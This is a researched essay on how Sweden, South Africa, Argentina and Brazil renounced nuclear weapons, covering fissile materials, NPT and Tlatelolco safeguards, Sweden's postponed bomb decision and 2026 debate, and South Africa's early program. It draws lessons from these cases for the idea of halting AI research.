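# How South Africa, Sweden, Brazil and Argentina gave up nuclear weapons programs, and what this implies for halting AI research

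## What the four countries had and what giving it up means

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, South Africa, Sweden, Brazil and Argentina each renounced nuclear weapons, meaning that they stopped seeking them or gave up those they had, whether or not they kept a civil nuclear industry. Sweden spent years preparing to build a bomb but never built one. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, developed advanced nuclear industries under military governments and eventually let each other's inspectors in. These cases interest people who want to halt AI research because each government gave up a powerful technology that was within its reach. What each one gave up depends on how far its nuclear program had progressed, and judging that requires some nuclear background.

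### Fissile material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in usable form, and making either requires costly industrial plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics*, calls obtaining this material a necessary but technically challenging step toward a bomb. Designing the weapon is the lesser obstacle, as Sweden found. Johan Bergenäs, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that by the late 1950s Swedish designers had mastered the essentials and deployment plans were ready. Sweden still lacked the plutonium for an arsenal.

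Enrichment is one route to fissile material. It raises the share of U-235, the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, and almost all the rest is U-238. Most power reactors need fuel with only a few per cent U-235, while uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) from 20% upward. The same kind of machinery can produce both, so a plant built for reactor fuel gives its owner part of a weapons option, meaning the materials, plants and knowledge that would let a state build a bomb soon after deciding to.

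The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. When U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, some of it turns into plutonium. The used fuel is intensely radioactive, and the plutonium is mixed with uranium and fission products, so a state also needs a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium chemically before it can be used in a weapon.

The type of reactor affects how easily outsiders can control or monitor a country's fuel supply. Light-water reactors, the most common kind, use ordinary water and need enriched fuel. A country with no enrichment plant has to buy that fuel abroad, and the seller can attach conditions or cut off supply. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen isotope deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, absorbs fewer neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. A country with its own uranium mines can then fuel the reactor itself. Many heavy-water designs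 also let operators change fuel while the reactor is running, which makes it harder for outsiders to track the fuel going in and out.

Sweden chose heavy water so that it would not depend on foreign fuel. It had large uranium reserves, and Bergenäs notes that mining its own fuel allowed it to avoid the political commitments that came with foreign purchases. But ordinary water contains only about 150 parts per million of deuterium, so heavy water has to be produced industrially, and a state that cannot make heavy water must find a supplier.

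Brazil and Argentina ended up on different technical routes. According to *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022), their joint inspectors now concentrate in Brazil on the plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges, and in Argentina on the power reactors that run on natural uranium and the plants that make their fuel. South Africa made its bombs from highly enriched uranium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants worldwide, uses a threshold called the significant quantity. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, and sets it at 25 kg of U-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kg of plutonium. The figures allow for processing losses and are used to set how often inspectors must visit. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant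 Quantity"*, says it is a mistake to read them as the minimum a bomb requires, as people often do. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already short. The threshold therefore depends partly on technical judgement and partly on what the IAEA can afford.

The IAEA also estimates how long a state that had already prepared and tested everything else would need to turn each material into finished metal components. The estimates are seven to ten days for HEU or plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for natural or low-enriched uranium. Inspectors focus on weighing material because once a prepared state has enough of it, others have little time to intervene.

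### What the treaties require

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Under the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so South Africa would have had to get rid of its bombs before it could honestly sign.

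Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), a non-nuclear-weapon member may not make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", or seek help in making them. Article III requires it to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Article IV preserves its right to civil nuclear energy, and the treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing as such. A member may therefore have most of what it would need to build a weapon, provided inspectors can see it.

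Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. According to Bergenäs, Sweden doubted that the nuclear powers would ever disarm, and joined West Germany and Italy in insisting on a right to withdraw.

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Operators keep records of every batch. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, put seals and cameras on stores, and take samples. How much this proves depends on the agreement the state has signed. An item-specific agreement covers only the plants and materials it lists, so inspectors may have the right to visit an imported reactor but not a home-built plant nearby. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all had such agreements before they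 gave up their weapons programs, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* names India, Israel and Pakistan as the states that still have them. A comprehensive agreement, which the NPT requires, covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, including any that the government has failed to declare.

Inspectors can check fairly directly whether a declaration is correct, but checking whether it is complete is harder because they must look for things nobody has told them about. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that some states with comprehensive agreements had been running undeclared activities at undeclared sites. In response, it began a program in 1993 to strengthen its methods, and in 1997 it introduced a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency still says it cannot offer absolute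 assurance. It relies partly on deterrence, because a government that expects early detection may not try to hide anything.

This system governs material and plants far more than knowledge, which matters for anyone considering a halt to *research*. The NPT encourages members to exchange scientific information about peaceful uses. Under the 1997 protocol, states report on research and development in fuel production, enrichment and reprocessing, but not on theoretical or basic scientific research. Sweden's government did ban weapons research in 1958, except for work on how to protect the country against nuclear attack, and the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, which South Africa signed in 1996, forbids all research on nuclear explosives. But the checks that make these promises credible are mostly on uranium and plutonium.

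Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967, before the NPT existed. It created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone to require IAEA safeguards. The amended text, *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), published by the treaty's supervisory agency, OPANAL, forbids members to let anyone else store or deploy nuclear weapons on their territory. The NPT allows a non-nuclear member to host an ally's weapons so long as the ally keeps control of them. An additional protocol to the Tlatelolco treaty binds the five nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. Argentina and Brazil signed the treaty in 1967, but it did not come fully into force for either of them until 1994.

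### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s many engineers seriously considered using nuclear blasts to dig canals and harbours or to open up mines. Article V of the NPT is devoted to the idea and promises non-nuclear members the benefits of such explosions at low cost, with the nuclear powers supplying the devices. Article II bars non-nuclear members from making their own, because it covers nuclear explosives for any purpose.

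Tlatelolco left more room, because Article 18 allows members to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, including with "devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons", if they give advance notice and respect the rest of the treaty. The treaty also defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to war. A government could argue from these provisions that it was free to develop an explosive for civil engineering, though critics could answer that any such explosive would also be suited to war.

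The critics had the stronger technical argument. A peaceful explosion and a weapon test need the same fissile material and the same kind of device, and they give the country the same experience. An observer could not tell from the hardware what a state intended, and the state itself did not have to decide. It could spend years on work that was consistent with plans to dig a canal, and leave the question of weapons to a later government. India called its 1974 test peaceful, but supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export controls.

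The ambiguity ended for Argentina and Brazil in 1991, when they signed an agreement renouncing nuclear weapons and all other nuclear explosive devices.

### How far each country got

Progress toward a bomb can be divided into four stages: research, plants that produce fissile material, a site prepared for a test, and finished weapons. Real programs do not always follow this order (Sweden planned how to use its bombs before it had the fissile material for them), but the stages show how much there was to give up.

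The table's NPT dates come from *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The South African entries rest mainly on the country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research organization. The Swedish entries rest mainly on Bergenäs, and most of those for Argentina and Brazil on Dunlap.

| Country | Start | Furthest point | Decision | Joined the NPT |
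|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1946 | Research, with advanced design work and heavy-water reactors; no bomb | Ban on weapons research in 1958; ambitions over by 1968 | Signed 19 August 1968, ratified 9 January 1970 |
| South Africa | 1970s; deterrence strategy from 1978 | Six finished weapons and a seventh partly built | Halt in 1989; order to dismantle on 26 February 1990 | 10 July 1991 |
| Argentina | Nuclear policy from 1945; faster growth under military rule | Enrichment plant; no known test site | Joint declaration of peaceful use in 1985; mutual inspection from 1991 | 10 February 1995 |
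| Brazil | Nuclear policy from 1945; faster growth under military rule | Enrichment plant, and a deep shaft widely taken for a test site | As for Argentina | 18 September 1998 |

Historians dispute whether Argentina and Brazil, in the last two rows, ever had weapons programs in the strict sense, meaning a government decision to build a bomb. Dunlap records that the military governments of the 1970s and early 1980s sped up their nuclear work, which alarmed observers in the United States, and that neither country promised to forgo weapons when the two agreed to cooperate in 1980. This is evidence that they kept the option open. On the stricter view, the two governments had no program to abandon and gave up the freedom to start one.

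"Giving it up" meant different things in the four countries. South Africa destroyed existing weapons, and Sweden stopped before making any. Argentina and Brazil closed down very little but changed who could inspect their facilities. The countries also differ in what they still have. Sweden has no enrichment or reprocessing plants and has cleared its HEU, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. South Africa still holds HEU for civil use, under IAEA safeguards. Argentina and Brazil are two of only six non-nuclear-weapon states able to enrich uranium. In all four countries, scientists kept the knowledge they had gained, and the state kept its legal right to leave the NPT. Renunciation in these cases meant that a state would need longer to build a bomb and that others would be more likely to notice if it tried.

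### Four explanations and a question about AI

Four conditions are usually proposed to explain why these governments gave up their programs. Central state control may have mattered, because a government that directs the plants and pays the scientists can order the work to stop. A change of regime may bring in leaders who have no stake in the program and see it as a burden left by their predecessors. A security guarantee, a stated or inferred promise that a stronger state will defend a weaker one, can remove the reason for wanting a bomb. In a regional bargain, two rivals each give up the option of building a bomb on the understanding that the other will too, and they arrange to check. The question for AI is whether any of these conditions could hold in a field where private companies do most of the work, many organizations take part and some results are already public. If so, governments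 might be able to bring about what the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 called relinquishment, choosing not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous.

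## Sweden: a decision postponed until the option lapsed

Sweden was the first of the four countries to renounce nuclear weapons, largely by putting off the decision on whether to build them. Tage Erlander, the Social Democrat who was prime minister from 1946 to 1969, persuaded first his party and then parliament to wait while scientists continued preparing. By August 1968, when Sweden signed the NPT, public opinion had turned and the armed forces had stopped pressing for the bomb. American policy had also made the reactors meant to supply plutonium for the bomb a poor investment.

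### One industry for two purposes

The armed forces took the first step within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when commanders asked the new defence research agency, FOA, to report on how Sweden might use the technology. Thomas Jonter, a historian who has worked on the program's archives since the late 1990s, writes in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019) that FOA's first report, in 1948, was optimistic. A program would be expensive, but Swedish science was fairly advanced and the country had large deposits of low-grade uranium ore.

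In 1947 the government had set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civil nuclear power. The state held four-sevenths of the shares, and 24 Swedish companies, mostly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, held the rest. FOA and AB Atomenergi signed an agreement in 1949 to divide the work. FOA took charge of weapons research as a whole, including bomb design and methods of turning plutonium into metal. AB Atomenergi would build the reactors and a reprocessing plant, and make the reactor fuel. It also had to look for a seller of heavy water who would not insist on inspecting how Sweden used it, as Jonter notes in an archival report for Sweden's nuclear regulator.

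Under this arrangement the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, could order weapons later without first paying for a separate industry. A heavy-water power reactor can produce both electricity and plutonium for weapons because the operator decides how long the fuel stays in. Fuel left in longer yields more electricity, but it also builds up plutonium-240, an isotope that makes the plutonium less suitable for bombs. An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium changes the fuel early and still generates some power.

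Between 1949 and 1968 FOA made four large studies of how Sweden could manufacture nuclear weapons, and AB Atomenergi made eight studies of which reactor would best supply the plutonium. By 1955 FOA had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb if it had plutonium. FOA's scientists planned for 100 tactical weapons, which are relatively small and intended for use against military forces.

The design work took place at Grindsjön, a secluded research site south of Stockholm. Andreas Persbo, an arms-control researcher, reconstructed the work in *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). By the end of the 1950s, about a hundred scientists and engineers were working on an implosion device, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. They ran calculations on one of the most powerful computers of the day, tested explosives with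 substitute materials, and compressed small samples of plutonium that Britain had supplied. Some later said that nobody had ever told them to build a weapon.

### How Erlander postponed the decision

Until the mid-1950s only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed whether Sweden should have nuclear weapons. In 1954 the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, published a report arguing that it should acquire them. He wanted them chiefly for use against an invasion, and thought they might also deter one. The report started a public debate, and the parties had to take sides. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals leaned that way without committing themselves, and the Centre Party had no position. The Social Democrats were split, and their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest voice against the bomb.

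Erlander was better prepared for the argument than most heads of government. He had studied some physics at university, read scientific papers, and talked regularly with Torsten Gustafson, a college friend who had become a physics professor. At first he leaned toward acquiring the weapons, but a decision either way might break up his party.

In February 1956 he proposed to the party's board that Sweden should wait. The government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements to decide, he argued, and a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and encourage other countries to follow. Both factions could accept this, because opponents gained time to campaign at home and abroad and supporters could get on with the technical preparations. The meeting was still heated, and Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked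 out in protest. The board agreed to put off the decision until 1958.

By 1958 the first reason no longer held, because scientists were confident they could build a bomb. The politics had become harder, with critics in the party, the press and a growing grassroots campaign. Erlander's government therefore presented two research programs. The "device program" would go ahead if the Riksdag chose to acquire weapons. The "protection program" would study how to defend the country against nuclear attack. The government recommended the protection program and said it was still too early for a final decision on the device program. In July 1958 the Riksdag voted FOA more money for protection research. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a decision on weapons would be premature. Even the Conservatives, who openly wanted tactical weapons, did not ask for a final decision then.

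The 1958 ban on weapons research in the table above was much weaker than the word "ban" suggests. In December 1958 Erlander announced a party committee to study the whole question, which he chaired and which included members from both camps. The committee struggled to draw a line between defensive and offensive research, because planning shelters, evacuation and air defence requires knowing what an enemy's bombs can do, and that leads researchers to study how the bombs work. It settled on a rule that nobody should do research directly aimed at making it possible to manufacture nuclear weapons. In practice FOA went on studying weapons design and estimating production costs, and Jonter concludes that protection research served as a cover for these preparations.

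A classified 1962 memorandum supports him. In it, the commander-in-chief's nuclear weapons group judged that Sweden could test weapons underground in its northern and western mountains, and that it could produce a weapon without testing. Persbo takes this as a sign of high confidence in the designs. The group would have had little basis for such a judgement if its researchers had worked only on civil defence.

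The committee reported at the end of 1959 and recommended another delay, until at least the mid-1960s, when international developments might show whether Sweden could be safe without nuclear arms. The Riksdag accepted this policy, known as "freedom of action", for several years. The government gave a reason and a rough date for each postponement, and when the date arrived it found grounds to postpone again.

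Erlander probably did not intend from the start to let the option lapse. According to Jonter, he began to have doubts in 1957 but kept them even from other leading Social Democrats. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that he now believed nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. He probably postponed the decision at first to keep the party together while he made up his mind, and later to avoid a fight once he had. Part of this account relies on his memoirs, which appeared in 1976, when it was easy to present the outcome as the result of patient thought.

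### The public and the armed forces change their minds

Opponents used the time to organize. In 1958, 21 prominent writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The network recruited across party lines but barred communists from speaking or holding prominent positions, so that critics could not dismiss it as a Soviet front. Unions, churches and temperance groups joined the opposition. Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. One influential argument was that a country with nuclear weapons gives its enemies a reason to strike first.

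| Swedish nuclear weapons | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1965 | 17% | 69% | 14% |

In the polls Jonter reports, support fell by 23 percentage points in eight years while opposition rose by 33, so opponents must have won over many former supporters as well as people who had been unsure.

The government helped bring about this change. In January 1957 Sweden took a seat on the UN Security Council and proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. Undén kept pressing for disarmament over the next few years. In 1961 he assigned the diplomat and sociologist Alva Myrdal to build a disarmament program, and from 1962 she represented Sweden in the new Eighteen Nations Disarmament Committee in Geneva. Cole (1996) argues in *Atomic Bombast* that years of such diplomacy created an anti-nuclear outlook among Swedes, and that leaders who had wanted to keep the choice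 open were then unwilling to face the political consequences of building nuclear weapons.

Support inside the armed forces weakened for different reasons. Swedish planners followed American strategy closely, and the Kennedy administration was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with large-scale nuclear strikes at the start of a war. Nuclear weapons began to look less central to a future war. The army and the navy expected most of the nuclear budget to go to the air force, and feared for their own shares of military spending. The air force was developing an expensive new fighter, and worried that paying for the bomb might force it to cut or cancel the aircraft.

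In 1954 a report by Sweden's commander-in-chief opened the debate by calling for nuclear weapons. In 1965 his successor wrote that the nuclear question was for politicians to decide, and asked only for money to continue research. Cole describes the same budget pressure at the national level, where Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear force all at once, and the Social Democrats would not give up the welfare state.

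### American missiles and American uranium

The United States opposed a Swedish bomb because it feared that if a peaceful democracy acquired one, many other countries would feel free to do the same. By 1960 this was firm policy. The United States had leverage because Sweden depended on it for weapons and nuclear technology.

Defence cooperation between Sweden and the United States deepened in the second half of the 1950s, and the Americans eventually allowed Sweden to buy and manufacture their missile systems. Swedish forces came to rely on this technology, so a government that defied Washington over the bomb would have risked its conventional defences. Jonter treats this dependence as leverage, but he does not describe an explicit threat to cut off supplies, and the Americans may not have needed to make one.

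The price of reactor fuel probably did more lasting damage to the program. Sweden had chosen heavy water when the great powers, especially the United States, guarded their enriched uranium closely. At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of its enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors much cheaper to run. The policy served non-proliferation because weapons-grade plutonium is harder to get from the used fuel of a light-water reactor than from that of a heavy-water one, and because every buyer had to promise not to use the uranium for weapons.

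Light-water reactors now offered Sweden cheaper electricity than the heavy-water reactors that suited its weapons plans. The 1949 agreement had rested on the assumption that the best civil reactor would also be a good source of plutonium, so that electricity customers would in effect pay for much of the weapons option. Once that stopped being true, anyone who wanted the plutonium had to justify the extra cost of heavy-water reactors on military grounds, while the armed services were already fighting over budgets. By the mid-1960s, light water had replaced heavy water in Swedish plans.

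### The disputed guarantee

Some historians say that the United States also offered Sweden protection, and that this is why Sweden gave up the bomb. One document from the National Security Council, which advises the US president, gives the claim some support. NSC 6006/1, written in 1960, set out American policy toward Denmark, Norway and Sweden. The council reasoned that a Soviet threat to Scandinavia would alarm other NATO allies in northern Europe. In a passage that Jonter quotes, the council wrote that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be ready to help defend it together with NATO or the UN.

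This was an instruction to American officials, and Jonter finds no evidence that anyone in Washington told the Swedish government about it. The passage is also narrower than a nuclear guarantee, because it covers only one scenario, makes American help part of a collective response, and does not mention nuclear weapons. But Jonter thinks that Swedish commanders noticed a change in American attitudes and took it to mean that the US nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. That belief made it easier for them, and for the Conservative Party, to give up the bomb.

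Other writers go further. The historian Björn Lundberg, in *Så påverkar Sveriges kärnvapenplaner från kalla kriget dagens försvar* (2026), an article on how the Cold War plans affect Swedish defence today, states that Sweden's leaders received informal American guarantees of help against a Soviet attack, and refers readers to a book on Sweden's secret ties with NATO. Persbo writes of a "deal" between the two governments, whose details both sides still seem to keep classified. He cites the historian Wilhelm Agrell, who pointed out that in the later 1960s the Swedish air force lengthened several runways so that strategic bombers could land on them, although Sweden had none. Persbo also passes on a report from the legal scholar Ove Bring that the air force fitted its tankers with nozzles made to NATO specifications.

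Physical preparations like these are good evidence that Sweden expected to work with Western air forces in a war, but much weaker evidence that it gave up the bomb in return for a promise of help. A country can prepare to receive help that nobody has promised. The timing does not fit such a bargain well either, because by 1965 the public had turned against the bomb and the commander-in-chief had stopped asking for it. Persbo himself says that few primary sources exist to confirm the closer relationship.

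In Cole's strategic explanation, Soviet officials warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders reasoned that having their own bomb would make the country a more likely target in a war between the blocs. This gave them a reason to stop whether or not they expected American protection.

The documents therefore show that the United States was prepared to help, and according to Jonter, Swedish officers believed something similar. But no message to this effect between the two governments has been found. They may still have had an understanding, because they would have avoided writing down one they wanted to hide, and Sweden's public policy of neutrality gave both a reason to hide it. On present evidence, though, Swedish commanders inferred a guarantee, and the claim that Washington traded protection for Sweden's renunciation of nuclear weapons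 remains unproven.

### What Sweden still lacked in 1968

Sweden signed the NPT with most of a weapons program in place. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that it could have produced weapons within a few years. But the program still lacked several parts, most seriously a reprocessing plant. In 1963 AB Atomenergi bought land for one at Sannäs, on the west coast, as far as possible from the Baltic. Engineers studied how to build it inside the cliffs, but the project never got beyond planning.

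Sweden also lacked a secure supply of heavy water. It had secretly bought five tonnes from Norway without conditions and hoped to build its own production plant at Ljungaverk in the north, but never did. Large amounts were available from the United States, but only if American inspectors could check the reactors that used it.

This condition limited what Sweden could do with Ågesta, a small power reactor south of Stockholm. Using an IAEA simulation tool, Persbo estimates that one full load of its fuel, removed within a year, would have contained nearly 27 kg of plutonium-239, more than three times the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. But at least some of Ågesta's heavy water was American, so Sweden could not use the reactor for weapons without breaking its word or being caught. In the later 1960s planners sketched a crash program that would have replaced the American water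 with Norwegian stocks, but nobody carried it out.

The larger reactor, at Marviken on the Baltic coast, was meant to supply the plutonium. According to Persbo, it was planned to produce about 80 kg of weapons-grade material a year, and operators could have changed its fuel without shutting it down. Peter Margen, who managed reactor projects at AB Atomenergi, recalled that his team chose this feature for economic reasons. He wrote that they had mentioned its possible military value to the company's management but had never been directed to provide it. His account shows that even the designers of a dual-use program can find it hard to say where it stops being civil.

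Marviken failed at both tasks. Because of a design flaw, it would have needed slightly enriched uranium, which only Britain's atomic energy authority could supply, and each batch of fuel would have had to stay in the reactor longer. It also needed about 185 tonnes of heavy water, most of which would have come from the United States. The reactor was meant to make Sweden independent of foreign suppliers, but it would have depended on two. Builders finished it in 1968, but it never received permission to load fuel.

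Sweden had no finished delivery system either. It planned to carry the bombs on two of its own aircraft, the Saab 32 Lansen and the Saab 35 Draken, but both needed further development. According to former FOA researchers, the weapon design was also unfinished, and Sweden had no laboratory able to shape plutonium metal and assemble a bomb. Persbo thinks Sweden could still have had a weapon in the early 1970s. This would have required a government willing to pay for all the missing parts and find a way around its suppliers' conditions, and no such government was likely to come to power.

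The remaining parts of the program soon ended. The state closed its uranium mine at Ranstad in 1969, after it had produced about 200 tonnes, and AB Atomenergi dropped the Sannäs project in 1970. The official reason for dropping Sannäs was opposition from the local council, though Persbo suspects the real reason was that the plant had lost its purpose when Marviken collapsed. Jonter and Cole both continue their accounts to 1972. The Stimson Center's summary of Cole's study says Sweden signed the NPT that year, but Sweden signed it in 1968.

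Sweden signed the IAEA's stronger inspection protocol in 1998, and its nuclear regulator wanted to show inspectors that the old weapons work had ended. It commissioned Jonter to trace what AB Atomenergi had done for FOA, which facilities had handled nuclear material, and how much plutonium, U-235 and heavy water the company had held. The regulator attached his report to Sweden's official declaration, which could have been incomplete if it had missed an old laboratory or a forgotten stock. The regulator had an interest in a favorable result, but it let a historian into the archives and published the findings for others to check.

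### Sweden's nuclear debate in 2026

Cole warned in 1996 that the Swedish decision was "more of a moratorium than an eternal ban", because a change in circumstances could revive the political will. Circumstances have changed a good deal since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Sweden ended two centuries of military non-alignment by joining NATO in March 2024, and doubts about American protection have since led European governments to look to France and Britain, Europe's only nuclear powers besides Russia.

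The subject returned to the news in January 2026, when *Dagens Nyheter*, a leading Swedish newspaper, argued in an editorial headline that nobody wanted to discuss Swedish nuclear weapons but that the country had to. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson then told the public broadcaster SVT that Sweden was talking to both France and Britain. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that he answered yes when asked whether Sweden could take part in a nuclear program with France, but stressed that the talks were not yet very precise. In early February the chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, indicated that Europe should consider developing a nuclear deterrent to reduce its dependence on the United States, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. By then, Swedish newspapers were debating a Swedish or even a joint Nordic bomb.

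Ministers took a narrower position. AFP's *Sweden's PM rules out hosting French nuclear arms in peacetime* (2026) reports that Kristersson, visiting a French aircraft carrier in Malmö on 27 February, ruled out hosting French nuclear weapons in peacetime but said that a war affecting Sweden would be "a completely different situation". Defence Minister Pål Jonson told Swedish radio that in a war the government would consider any option that could secure the country's survival. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, relaying a Bloomberg report of his remarks, added that Swedish law contains no explicit ban on stationing nuclear weapons. A government could therefore change the peacetime policy without repealing a law.

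On 2 March President Emmanuel Macron invited European allies into what he called forward deterrence, and Sweden and Denmark accepted the same day. Their prime ministers' joint statement, *Udtalelse af Sveriges statsminister Ulf Kristersson og Danmarks statsminister Mette Frederiksen* (Kristersson and Frederiksen, 2026), said that the French talks would complement NATO's deterrent and that entering them did not change either country's policy on nuclear weapons. French and Swedish officials held the first meeting of a joint nuclear steering group in Paris on 23 April and agreed on a roadmap, according to *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group* (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The French offer includes strategic consultations, a part in French nuclear exercises and the possible deployment of French nuclear-capable aircraft, according to the European Parliament's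 research service (EPRS, 2026). For Sweden this could mean joining exercises and protecting French aircraft, according to an SVT report carried in *Paris and Stockholm Discuss the Role of Nuclear Weapons in European Security* (BB.LV, 2026).

Sweden could accept the protection of French nuclear weapons, or even host them, and still comply with the NPT, because France keeps full control of its arsenal. A Swedish or Nordic bomb would breach the treaty unless Sweden first withdrew. Sweden would also be further from building a bomb than it was in the 1960s, when it had heavy-water reactors, a uranium mine and a site for a reprocessing plant. The 1957 and 1965 polls measured opinion on a Swedish bomb, so they don't show what Swedes think of a French one.

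The September 2026 election put the policy in some doubt. The centre-left parties won 176 seats to 173, but the Social Democratic leader, Magdalena Andersson, failed to form a government. The Centre Party then changed sides, and parliament re-elected Kristersson on 30 November at the head of a four-party minority coalition. It holds 136 of the 349 seats and depends on the right-wing populist Sweden Democrats (Deutschlandfunk, *Kristersson wird erneut Regierungschef in Schweden*, 2026). The prime minister who opened the French talks remains in office, though not securely. Critics are still making their case. At an event in the Swedish parliament on 11 November, Tytti Erästö of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued that nuclear deterrence is unsustainable as a security strategy and carries risks for Sweden (SIPRI, 2026).

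The 2027 French presidential election is a larger uncertainty. Marine Le Pen led the polls in the autumn of 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Sverige kan bli kärnvapenkompis med en Putin-kramare*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. She has given the scheme vague support, but Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear policy, told the *Journal* that her presidency would weaken its credibility with both Russia and the allies. In the 1960s Swedish officers found it easier to give up the bomb because they believed a stronger power would protect them. If Swedes came to doubt both American and French protection, the newspaper argument for a Swedish bomb would be harder to dismiss.

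## South Africa: six bombs built and taken apart

South Africa got much further than Sweden, with almost no public debate. A few ministers and officials decided to build nuclear weapons, and in 1989 an equally small group decided to get rid of them. Parliament learned of both decisions on 24 March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had once had six bombs.

Most of the evidence comes from people who ran the program. One of the most detailed accounts is a conference paper by Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons. He knew the program well, but he was defending his corporation's part in it.

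### From uranium mining to a test site

South Africa was a major uranium producer, and its nuclear scientists wanted to sell something more valuable than ore. In 1969 they got encouraging laboratory results from their own enrichment process. It spun a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen through a fixed tube so that the heavier molecules moved toward the wall. Prime Minister John Vorster told parliament about the process in July 1970. He stressed its peaceful uses and offered to accept safeguards, subject to conditions.

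South Africa began building a pilot plant, the Y Plant, in 1971 at Valindaba, next to the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria. The whole plant was running by March 1977, and operators drew off the first small quantity of HEU in January 1978. In August 1979 a runaway reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen shut the plant down, and it produced no more HEU until July 1981.

Mining was also the official reason for developing an explosive. The United States was promoting peaceful nuclear explosions, and in 1971 South Africa's minister of mines approved preliminary research on them. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington 1999), a sourced chronology, records that a small team began work in 1972 at a propulsion laboratory in the Cape and tested a scale model in May 1974. The team had chosen a gun-type design, which fires one piece of HEU into another so that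 together they sustain an explosive chain reaction. It is the simplest kind of nuclear bomb, though it needs a lot of HEU. In 1974, after receiving a report that a nuclear explosive was feasible, Vorster approved its development and an underground test site.

Stumpf maintains that the program was still solely peaceful at that point and that its official purpose changed in about 1977. But De Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the government had decided on a deterrent as early as 1974 (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). Other officials and agencies gave other dates.

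| Account | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence report of 1983, cited by Barletta and Ellington | 1973 | Formal start of a weapons program |
| De Klerk | 1974 | Limited nuclear deterrent |
| Stumpf | 1974, then about 1977 | Peaceful explosive, then a deterrent |
| Armscor officials, cited by Barletta and Ellington | October 1978 | Shift from peaceful explosives to weapons |

The earlier dates are more convincing. A coup in Portugal in 1974 led to the end of Portuguese rule in Angola and Mozambique, which South Africa had treated as a buffer, and Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, use a defence department memorandum of March 1975 to show that the government already thought it had to plan for a nuclear attack. A peaceful beginning also suits the AEC best, because Stumpf's predecessors did the early work on the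 explosive. Vorster may not have felt any need to choose between peaceful and military purposes, since one device would have served either.

Workers drilled three test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. One ran into bad ground, and the other two reached depths of 180 to 200 metres, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *PPNN Workshop, Zimbabwe, April 2-4, 1993* (1993), a summary of information presented days after de Klerk's speech. A Soviet satellite detected the site on 30 July 1977. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, both governments pressured Pretoria, and in August Vorster ordered the site abandoned.

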